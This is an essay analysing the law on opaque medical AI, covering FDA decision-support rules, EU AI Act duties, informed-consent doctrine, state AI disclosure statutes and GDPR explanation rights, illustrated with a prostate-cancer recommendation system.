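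The rest of the fourth criterion supports the reading that data sources and test results alone do not show the basis of an opaque recommendation. Under that criterion, the doctor is not supposed to rely primarily on the recommendation. If she follows the system whenever they disagree, because its record is better than hers, she is relying primarily on it. That may be the best policy for her patients, but Congress did not exempt that use.

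The developer could try to fix this by adding a post-hoc explanation, such as "tumour size +25, age +15". This would tell the doctor which variables mattered and address one of FDA's objections to the mammography software. However, FDA's list of recommended disclosures doesn't include evidence that the explanation matches what the model did. In one study, He and colleagues made their explanations of insulin doses more convincing to specialists without changing the dosing model. A developer could therefore move its product closer to exemption by adding an explanation that hides a flaw in the model.

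If the system fails the test, the developer can still sell it, but FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The agency does not have to make the developer explain each recommendation. The Act's approach is sensible in principle, since either the doctor can check the advice or a regulator can check the product. The danger is that a developer will wrongly decide its product is exempt, and the product will get neither check.

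### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is harder for regulators to check. Developers have usually tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA says generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

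FDA published a discussion paper on the problem on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA paper's main idea, a grid for judging risk. The grid rates software by what it does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A generative version of the prostate system would carry a fairly high risk, because it would steer the doctor towards a treatment and its mistakes could lead to needless surgery or an untreated cancer. But FDA has not said how much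 evidence it would want at each point on the grid, or which generative tools count as devices.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Doctors would then have less evidence in the early months, when they also have the least experience with the product.

Under another proposal, a company that makes a general-purpose model could voluntarily give FDA information about it. Other developers who build products on that model could then, with permission, refer to this information when applying to sell a device. This might help FDA, but it wouldn't necessarily give doctors any more information.

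*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, health care providers and device companies. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI.

Earlier consultations show more clearly where physicians and device makers disagree. After an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed said the agency already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways for authorizing devices (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). When FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new requirements.

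The AMA has been more specific about what the software should show doctors. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that the AMA welcomed the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices because it recommended clearer labelling and better communication of validation results. The AMA urged the agency to finish the guidance.

Device labelling rules will not help doctors who use generative AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. After the August paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

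### Health record software and discriminatory tools

A separate federal rule covers AI that comes with electronic health record software. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software through its health technology office, ONC. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

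A rule called HTI-1 requires developers of certified software to give users detailed information about any predictive tool, including AI, that they supply as part of the software. This information, often called a model card, is meant to let clinicians judge whether a tool is fair, valid, effective and safe. The hospital's doctors should be able to consult a card if the prostate system came with the hospital's record software, but the rule would not require one if the hospital bought the system separately from another company.

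HHS has proposed to abolish the requirement for model cards. The change is among the revisions to seven certification criteria in its draft rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which would also remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described the requirement as still in force in January 2026, and it remains in force until HHS finalises the change.

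According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reasons are that nobody has shown that the cards are clinically useful and that the White House wants less regulation of AI. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to HHS about the proposal and compared model cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is a good one, since a busy doctor may ignore the card as many shoppers ignore the label. But a hospital choosing between products has more time to read the card, and would have to negotiate for the same information without it.

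CTA, a trade association for technology companies, has complained that its members can't tell where FDA's authority over decision support ends and ONC's begins.

Hospitals also have duties under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. A 2024 HHS rule applies it to tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals and practices covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination.

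The prostate system uses age, so the hospital would have to review it. Age can be a legitimate factor, because a man needs to live long enough to benefit from having his cancer removed. But if the system is much less accurate for men over 75, the hospital could warn doctors or restrict its use. To do so, it needs to know the system's inputs and its results by age group, which the rule does not require the developer to supply. The rule also does not require the hospital to explain individual recommendations to the doctor.

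### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Software that informs treatment decisions for individual patients generally counts as a medical device there and usually needs assessment by an independent body. The AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI in such devices as high-risk.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the prostate case the deployer is the hospital, which must receive instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include information about the training and test data and state how well the system performs for particular groups. They should disclose, for example, that it is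 much less accurate for men over 75.

Much of this resembles what the FDA recommends, except that in Europe it will be a legal duty instead of a way to avoid regulation. Article 13 doesn't clearly require an explanation of each recommendation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that a black box complies if the instructions disclose what it cannot explain. A hospital could answer that its doctors cannot interpret a recommendation of "surgery" without knowing what produced it.

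Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The prostate doctor can easily override the system, since no operation happens unless she and the patient agree to it, but it is hard for her to know when she should. Accuracy figures for different groups would help her decide, but they wouldn't reveal that the system had relied on a stray phrase in a referral letter.

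Developers of AI medical devices do not have to comply with either article yet. The Act originally required them to comply from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed revising medical device law so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

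## What a doctor must tell the patient under consent law

Labels and instructions for software inform the doctor. How much of that information she has to pass on to the patient depends on the law of informed consent. Cohen quotes a common American list of what a patient must prove to win a consent claim:

1. The doctor failed to disclose a specific risk that the law required her to disclose.
2. That risk came about and harmed him.
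3. He, or a prudent person in his position, would have decided differently if she had disclosed it.
4. No exception, such as an emergency, excused her silence.

The states disagree mainly about the first item. Some also limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so a doctor there who used AI to choose a tablet might not have to disclose anything. The man with prostate cancer had an operation, so this limit does not affect him.

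### Who decides what the patient needs to know

Under the professional standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in 1960, a doctor must tell the patient whatever a reasonable doctor would in the same circumstances. Under the patient standard, the doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant. According to Cohen, US states are split roughly evenly between the two.

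The best-known case for the patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended spinal surgery but did not mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that warning patients of the risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

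The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and held that medical custom does not determine what a doctor must tell a patient. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom on disclosure, and they feared that expert witnesses would present their personal opinions as custom. They also reasoned that the choice belongs to the patient, and that doctors would take away part of that choice if they alone decided what he should know. A doctor still need not list every remote risk, or dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, and a court must judge her by what she knew or should have known at the time.

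The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal whose rule also applies in England. According to the Legal Action Group's summary, a doctor did not tell a pregnant woman about a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth, which then occurred. Most women who heard of the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts had applied the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. The Supreme Court dropped that test for disclosure because doctors differ in how far they respect their patients' choices, and medical science cannot resolve that difference.

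Under *Montgomery*, a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would probably matter to this particular patient. The second part of this test goes further than *Canterbury*, which considered only a reasonable person. The UK Supreme Court took it from an Australian case about a woman who was blind in one eye. She had asked anxiously about risks, and a small risk to her other eye mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

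Doctors still decide which treatments are worth discussing. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had chest pains because, in her professional judgement, they were inappropriate for him. He died, and his family argued that she should have offered him the choice. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the professional test determines whether an alternative is reasonable. But as Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains, a doctor who has identified several reasonable treatments cannot mention only the one she prefers.

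In the prostate case, many competent doctors would consider surveillance reasonable, so the doctor has to discuss it even if the AI system displays only the word "surgery".

### Whether she must say that she used AI

Some statutes require a notice, but otherwise there is no clear rule on whether doctors must tell patients that they used AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed for Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), said that there was little case law and that consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases on other subjects, as Cohen did in 2020.

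Cohen begins by noting that a doctor's recommendation has many sources. She may draw on a half-remembered lecture, journal articles, her last 30 patients and what her colleagues did when she was training. Nobody expects her to recite all this. If AI is one more influence of the same kind, she need not mention it under either standard. Cohen also mentions a ruling that doctors need no separate consent to use forceps in a delivery, because forceps are just a tool for carrying out treatment the patient has already accepted.

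A patient would prefer to compare the AI system to a substitute surgeon. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man said he had asked for a particular urologist, but two of that doctor's partners operated instead. New Jersey's highest court let him sue. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's highest court ruled that a doctor needs the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. If an AI system in effect makes the decision, the patient has also received a substitute for his doctor's work. Cohen would choose this comparison if he had to argue the patient's side, and he thinks it is strongest when the doctor adopts the system's advice automatically. Its weakness is that these cases are about who operated, and courts have seldom applied consent law to how a doctor reaches a diagnosis or recommendation.

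Financial interests are a less promising comparison for AI advice. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without revealing that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's cells. The California Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgement. AI affects a doctor's judgement too, but hospitals normally buy it to help patients. The comparison is much stronger if a hospital installs a system to save money and it steers patients away from expensive treatments that would suit them better.

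The last comparison is with a doctor's inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a Wisconsin surgeon had not told a patient how little experience he had with a difficult brain operation, which left her quadriplegic. The state's highest court held that a reasonable patient would have considered that information material. AI can help an ordinary doctor advise like a specialist, and a patient might want to know that the doctor could not do so alone. But Cohen reports that a substantial majority of courts reject claims like Johnson's, on the theory that only information about the procedure itself is material.

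His conclusion is that existing doctrine "does not robustly support an obligation to disclose the use of medical AI/ML", where ML means machine learning. He finds a duty easier to argue for in four situations:

- The patient asks how the doctor reached her recommendation, and she misleads him.
- The AI system is really in charge of the decision, or has a central role in it.
- The way the system is set up may conflict with the patient's best interests, for example by recommending against better but more costly treatment.
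- The doctor has no good reason to believe that the system reaches good decisions.

Even in these situations, Cohen thinks the patient's case is "still far from easy". A Pennsylvania court rejected a consent claim by a patient who had asked about the surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer. The court suggested that a fraud claim might work instead. The prostate doctor may well be in the second situation if she always follows the system when it disagrees with her.

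*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) disputes the idea that using AI is like consulting a colleague. AI tools have an uneven record of helping patients, and their advice often can't be explained. They usually prompt an action instead of supplying information, and tend to appear on the doctor's screen without her asking. The uneven record seems the most important of these differences, and it is close to the last situation on Cohen's list. Whether the doctor asked for the advice should matter much less to a patient.

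A doctor may also have ethical reasons to disclose more than a court would demand. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors rarely discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or risk calculators with patients, although these tools affect treatment. They accept that AI may be different, since knowing that AI had guided their care would change how many patients viewed it. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. They offer hospitals and doctors a framework for deciding what to disclose. They focus on tools that work under human oversight because autonomous AI is still rare in health care.

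*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* also proposes a graduated approach, with simple disclosure for low-risk systems, full informed consent for high-risk ones, and an intermediate step called assent. A system that recommends cancer surgery would presumably need full consent. The worry about overwhelming patients is weak in the prostate case, because the man has one large decision to make and one system influenced it.

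Adding a sentence about AI to the hospital's admission form would be the easiest way to comply with a disclosure rule, but it would achieve very little. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* observes that these forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them.

### What patients want to know

Many people say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces the article by Mello and her colleagues and quotes their summary of recent surveys. In these, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. When asked whether they would like to be told about AI in their own care, 63% answered "very true".

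Such answers don't prove that the information is material. A patient may want to know about the AI system and still choose the same operation. Cohen suggests a better test, which is to describe a case to two groups of people, mention AI to only one, and see whether that group accepts the recommendation less often. In 2020 he knew of no published study that did this. The closest he found was a 2017 survey of more than 11,000 people about surgery by a robot that studies had shown to be better than a doctor. In Nigeria 69% would have accepted major surgery by the robot, compared with 27% in the UK. Having a robot operate is a much bigger step than having software advise a surgeon, but the gap suggests that a "reasonable patient" may not want the same things everywhere.

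*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 men in nearly the same position as the one in this example. All were patients with localised prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. They read about software that would combine blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to judge whether a patient needed a biopsy. In the survey, 45.1% were willing to use AI tools in their own care, 45.1% were uncertain and 9.8% were unwilling. Among the 28 who were uncertain or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human contact and 48% about errors and who would be responsible for them.

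The researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 physicians. Some patients wanted more information so that they could stay involved in decisions, while others preferred to rely on their doctor. All the data come from one hospital, where 90.2% of the men surveyed rated their past care as good or very good. The software in the scenario advised on a biopsy, a much smaller step than removing the prostate. The study shows that prostate patients disagree about AI, but it does not measure how many would refuse an operation because of it.

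A survey of patients' attitudes could help a claimant persuade a jury, but it couldn't settle what a "reasonable patient" would want to know. As Cohen points out, that standard is partly a judgement about what people ought to care about, and attitudes may change as AI becomes familiar.

### Whether she must say that nobody can explain the advice

Cohen concludes that an unexplainable AI system is usually more like aspirin than a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works, and this doesn't breach the duty of informed consent. A patient would certainly want to know if a doctor chose treatments by shaking a Magic 8-Ball. The doctor has no reason to think the toy gives good answers, but she does have a reason to trust a drug or a well-tested AI system, even if it is second-hand, such as FDA approval.

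On this view, a doctor has a stronger duty to tell patients that an AI product is untested than to tell them that no one can explain its advice. This duty would be strongest for doctors who use products no regulator has checked, including those a developer has wrongly judged exempt from FDA review. Cohen acknowledges that such a rule might push hospitals towards tested products, but he asks why lawmakers wouldn't simply require the testing.

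Two cases about unfamiliar equipment offer patients a little more support. A Connecticut court held that a dentist should have told her patient that she was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that wasn't ready for business. In Utah, a hospital used a ventilator that was there for a sales demonstration. It failed while staff were moving an injured child, who died soon afterwards. The court held that a hospital should itself obtain consent before it allows the use of unfamiliar equipment. These cases would help patients most if the hospital had only just installed the AI system. Cohen treats the Utah ruling as an outlier that later courts have not built on.

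In 1989 Howard Brody proposed a stricter rule, under which doctors should think out loud, explaining the basis of a recommendation in terms the patient can follow. A doctor using a black box could easily comply if this means saying that she relied on a system nobody can explain and why she trusts it, but she could never comply if it means explaining why the system recommended surgery. Cohen doubts that the proposal fits existing law, since doctors regularly give advice without mentioning the colleagues and articles they relied on.

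Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that doctors should sometimes disclose three risks of black-box AI, depending on how serious and how likely the harm would be.

One risk is an attack on the system's data. Someone could change a few pixels in a scan, invisibly to the human eye, so that the AI system classifies healthy tissue as cancer. Some US courts require disclosure only of risks that are "inherent" in a procedure, which would seem to exclude crimes by outsiders. Kiener replies that this risk is inherent because the attack doesn't alter the software, so repairing the software wouldn't remove the danger. That answers the objection, but his evidence on how likely such attacks are is weak. It concerns ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals, such as the surge during the COVID-19 pandemic, which are a poor guide to how often anyone alters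 a scan. A claimant would struggle to show that such an uncertain risk was material.

Bias is a stronger example. The law doesn't make doctors disclose their own biases before treating someone, but Kiener argues that silence about an AI's biases is more misleading, because patients know that people can be prejudiced and tend to assume that machines are not. The argument is most convincing when the doctor has figures. In the earlier invented example, the prostate system is right for only 70% of men over 75 and a doctor is right for 85%. A reasonable man of 80 would want to know that before accepting the system's advice. Cohen also sees a possible role for consent where the training data may not represent the patient's group, especially if the system still does better than the alternative.

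Kiener's third risk is that the patient may not fit the system's assumptions. His example is the pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as low-risk, a rating that held only if they received the usual treatment. He concedes that this is a "meta-risk", meaning a risk that the risk assessment is wrong, and that doctors don't normally have to disclose those. But if a doctor tells a patient that an assessment is tailored to him, Kiener thinks she must also tell him how it could go wrong. This seems right, though such a duty does not help a patient whose doctor never mentioned a personalised assessment.

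*Canterbury* limits the duty to disclose to what a doctor knows or should know. If the words "for surgery" in a referral letter produced the AI's recommendation, and nobody could have discovered this, the doctor has not withheld anything from the patient.

### Whether she must say that she overrode it

Cohen raises this question at the start of his article but doesn't answer it separately. The answer would matter if the prostate case were reversed, so that the system recommended surveillance and the doctor recommended surgery without mentioning the disagreement.

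The comparison with a substituted surgeon no longer works, because the man got the judgement of the doctor he chose. Yet the missing information probably matters more to him than in the original case. On the invented figures, the system is right in at least 60% of its disagreements with the doctor. If he learned that it favoured surveillance, he would have good reason to hesitate, much as he would if a specialist had disagreed with his doctor.

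Her best defence is that she described the treatment, the alternatives and the risks of each, which is mostly what courts expect of doctors. The system's advice was evidence about which option was better, not another option or another risk of surgery. That may well be enough under current law, but I expect a court would find it harder to excuse her for not saying that she had overridden the system than for not saying that she had followed it. The omission would be easier to excuse if she had a solid reason to override the system, such as knowing that it was unreliable for men of his age.

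Doctors may also need to disclose pressure to follow the system's advice. A hospital might make doctors justify every departure from that advice, or an insurer might pay only for the treatment the system recommends. Cohen would like the law to develop so that patients hear about such restrictions, because a third party is limiting a choice that patients think their doctor is making.

### How the prostate patient's claim would end

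In the original case, the doctor followed the system. If she described surveillance as well as surgery, she covered the treatment, its risks and the reasonable alternative, which is what American courts usually look for and what the UK Supreme Court requires. She also warned the man about incontinence and impotence, the injuries he suffered. Most courts would probably reject his claim, even though she never mentioned AI.

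For his claim to survive, the patient has to describe the undisclosed risk differently. He could call it the risk of an unnecessary operation because the AI system had picked the wrong option. If a court accepts that this risk was material, he can also show that it occurred, at least in a hypothetical case where everyone knows that surveillance would have suited him better.

The patient still has to prove that disclosure would have changed his decision. The D.C. Circuit used an objective test, asking what a prudent person in the patient's position would have done, because an injured patient's own answer is a guess shaped by hindsight. A complete disclosure would have included the AI system's record, which is better than the record of doctors working alone. A prudent person would take that as a reason to accept the recommendation.

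His best reply is that he would have asked a second doctor who did not use AI. But suppose there is a 60% chance that a prudent man would have sought a second opinion, and a 70% chance that the second doctor would have recommended surveillance and persuaded him. The chance that he would have avoided surgery is then 42%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil claimant normally has to meet. The 70% is a guess, because overall accuracy figures don't show how often doctors are right about the men the system gets wrong.

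A claim for battery, meaning unauthorised physical contact, would avoid the problem of causation. In a Pennsylvania case that Cohen describes, a patient agreed to have one surgeon operate, but another began the operation. The court said such a patient could recover at least nominal damages even if unharmed. But the AI system never touched the man with prostate cancer, and he had agreed to the operation he received.

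The patient would have a stronger claim if he had asked beforehand whether a computer had chosen the treatment and said he would not trust one, and the doctor had answered falsely. Misleading a patient who asks is the first situation on Cohen's list, and the question would be evidence from before the injury that the information mattered to him. In England he could also rely on the second half of the *Montgomery* test, because the doctor knew what this particular patient cared about, but he would still have to persuade the court that the AI's role was a risk of the treatment.

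### Consent to advice that nobody understands

A patient can give valid consent without understanding why an AI system recommended surgery, because he is consenting to the surgery itself. He needs to understand what it involves, its risks and the alternatives. The UK Supreme Court described patients as adults who can accept that treatment is uncertain and may involve risks, and it allows them to decline information about those risks. If a patient wants to know how far to trust the system's advice, his doctor can tell him how often it is right for similar patients, which will be more useful than an explanation of its calculations.

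*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2020 review, reported no consensus among ethicists on whether valid consent requires disclosing that an algorithm is opaque. But patients often consent to ordinary treatment without fully understanding it. Cohen cites research showing that most patients do not understand the information doctors give them, even after careful efforts to explain it.

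A patient's right to refuse could also become less useful. The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that malpractice law will eventually push doctors to use AI for diagnosis once it clearly outperforms them. A patient who objected might then find no doctor willing to work without it. Cohen doesn't consider this a failure of consent if AI produces better results, because patients have no right to outdated tests either.

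Consent does not excuse carelessness. In *Canterbury* the judges treated the failure to warn and the allegedly careless surgery as separate claims, and sent both to the jury. Even if Spence had disclosed the risk of paralysis, he could still have been liable for causing it by making the stitches too tight. Other US courts have held that doctors need not disclose the dangers of a badly performed procedure, which implies that patients don't agree to those dangers. Kiener takes a similar view of AI and thinks that a patient who validly consents takes on the risk of bias in the system, at least if the doctor met her professional obligations.

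None of those rulings concerned AI, but the same reasoning should apply. If an 80-year-old man signs a form saying that AI can make mistakes, he accepts the risk of errors that can happen even when a careful doctor uses the system. He does not excuse a doctor who knew the system was unreliable for men over 75 and followed it anyway. Whether the doctor was careless is a question for malpractice law.

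## Statutes that give patients notice, an explanation or a refusal

Consent law seldom requires doctors to mention AI, so some legislatures have passed statutes that do. Most of these statutes entitle patients only to notice that AI was used. A few, mainly in Europe, entitle them to an explanation, a decision by a human or a way to object. A doctor nearly always approves the final decision, so the value of each right depends heavily on whether the statute still applies after that approval.

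### Notice in California, Texas and other states

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers messages to patients, not treatment. It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken communication about a patient's health. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

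Any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" is also exempt. The statute doesn't define a review, so a quick glance may be enough. The American Medical Association's *AMA AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024) gives the usual argument for such exemptions, that a tool may need less disclosure if a physician independently validates its output. That is reasonable when the physician does check, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that many physicians would miss mistakes.

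The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows a practitioner to use AI for "diagnostic purposes", which include recommending a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. This describes the prostate system almost exactly. The doctor must act within her licence, review any records the AI creates and tell her patients that she uses the technology. The law makes no exception for a doctor who checks the advice or rejects it. But as the National Law Review points out, it doesn't specify what the notice must contain or whether it must be in writing.

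A second Texas law, HB 149, now chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), requires a notice whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The notice is due by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. It must be clear and in plain language, but it can be a hyperlink to a web page.

The notice this law prescribes tells the patient that he is interacting with an AI system, but the man with prostate cancer never interacted with one. Lawyers and doctors therefore disagree about whether the law covers cases like his. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient "interacts with" AI, which fits the wording of the notice. The law firm note AGG's *Texas Requires Providers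 to Make Disclosures to Patients* says the duty could cover any AI used in connection with care, which fits the wording that triggers the duty. The dispute hardly matters for this man, since SB 1188 covers him anyway.

| Law | In force since | Does the doctor's review end the duty? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Yes | Action by the medical boards against doctors, and by state regulators against clinics and hospitals |
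| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | No | Up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one; possible loss of licence after three violations |
| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | No | $10,000–$12,000 for a violation the provider could have cured, $80,000–$200,000 for one it couldn't |

ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* gives the start date for California, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in August 2026. Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general must give a provider 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A late notice does little for a patient who has already had his operation, so a court might well put his case in the category with higher penalties.

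Utah's SB 149 of 2024 required members of more than 30 health professions to disclose generative AI conspicuously before communicating with a patient. Colorado's SB 205, passed the same year, covered any AI that is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a phrase broad enough to include cancer treatment. The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to address them before its planned start in February 2026. According to the American Medical Association, Utah passed another law on clinical AI in 2025, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws that year on AI in mental health care.

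The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so providers have to comply with these laws unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

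### Notice in the European Union and France

The EU's AI Act has a notice rule that looks broader than California's. Article 26(11), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in making decisions about them. Because the rule covers systems that only assist, it applies even when a doctor approves the decision. A deployer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

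But the rule covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In health care these include deciding who is eligible for public services, ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. The prostate system is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is listed in the annex, so its patients get no notice under Article 26(11). The rule also does not apply yet. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), and the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

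*Article L4001-3 of the French Public Health Code*, in French Business Law's English translation, requires a professional who decides to use a medical device that learned from massive data to ensure that the patient has been informed of its use and, where appropriate, of the resulting interpretation. The duty covers prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and it applies whether or not the doctor agrees with the device.

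The provision doesn't say that clinicians must notify patients before using AI. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment, such a requirement would have been unworkable because radiologists, ophthalmologists and laboratory doctors often analyse a patient's results before they meet the patient, and may not decide to use AI until they do the analysis. They can then tell the patient only at the appointment, after the system has run.

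It is also unclear how firmly the French duty binds doctors today. Article L4001-3 leaves some details to a ministerial order. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from the French health authority and data protection regulator, reports that officials were still drafting the implementing texts in February 2026. A hospital might argue that the duty is incomplete until the order appears. But the guide lists the duty among existing legal obligations, and the legal office of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP) takes the same view in *Intelligence artificielle en santé*. The article sets no penalty of its own.

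### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. It applies to decisions based on the system's output, even when a human makes them. But Article 86 also covers only Annex III systems, which excludes the prostate patient. It is not on the Act's list of obligations that carry the €15 million fine, although member states must set penalties for any infringement.

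The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no exception for medical devices. It gives a person who is subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement, but giving her a complicated formula alone would not.

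A hospital could give the prostate patient that kind of explanation even for a black box, by changing the inputs and running the system again, as Babic and colleagues suggested for doctors. But staff would only learn about the inputs they thought to change. If the words "for surgery" in a referral letter had produced the recommendation, varying his age and tumour size might never reveal it.

The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

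This right applies only if the decision is based *solely* on automated processing, so a patient has no claim to the explanation if a doctor genuinely decides. Renner and colleagues note that the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores requires human intervention to go beyond simple validation. The court treated the score itself as the decision if the lender relied on it heavily.

The prostate patient could argue that the system's recommendation was the real decision, because his doctor always follows the system when she disagrees with it. That argument is reasonable, but the hospital could answer convincingly that she examined him and discussed the alternatives before he agreed to the operation himself. A loan applicant has no comparable say in her credit score. Awkwardly for patients, the rule also entitles them to less explanation of the AI the more carefully their doctor thinks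 for herself.

### A human decision, and a right to refuse

The GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless that person explicitly consents or a law allows them. Renner and colleagues conclude that neither exception currently applies to medical care in France. The professional treating the patient must supervise every decision there, and they recommend that a human review all of the system's results when the procedure is invasive. Their guide also advises hospitals to record when a doctor departs from the AI's advice and why.

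American law is patchier. California's SB 1120, another 2024 law, allows only a physician or other competent professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It applies to health plans, so it would protect the man if his insurer had let software deny payment for surgery, but not if his doctor had followed her own software's advice without thinking.

AB 3030 and the two Texas laws do not give a patient the right to refuse the AI and keep his doctor, though he can still decline the operation. The French guide recommends against asking for separate consent to AI in routine care, partly because patients and doctors are not on an equal footing. It treats fair information and a right to object as enough in most situations.

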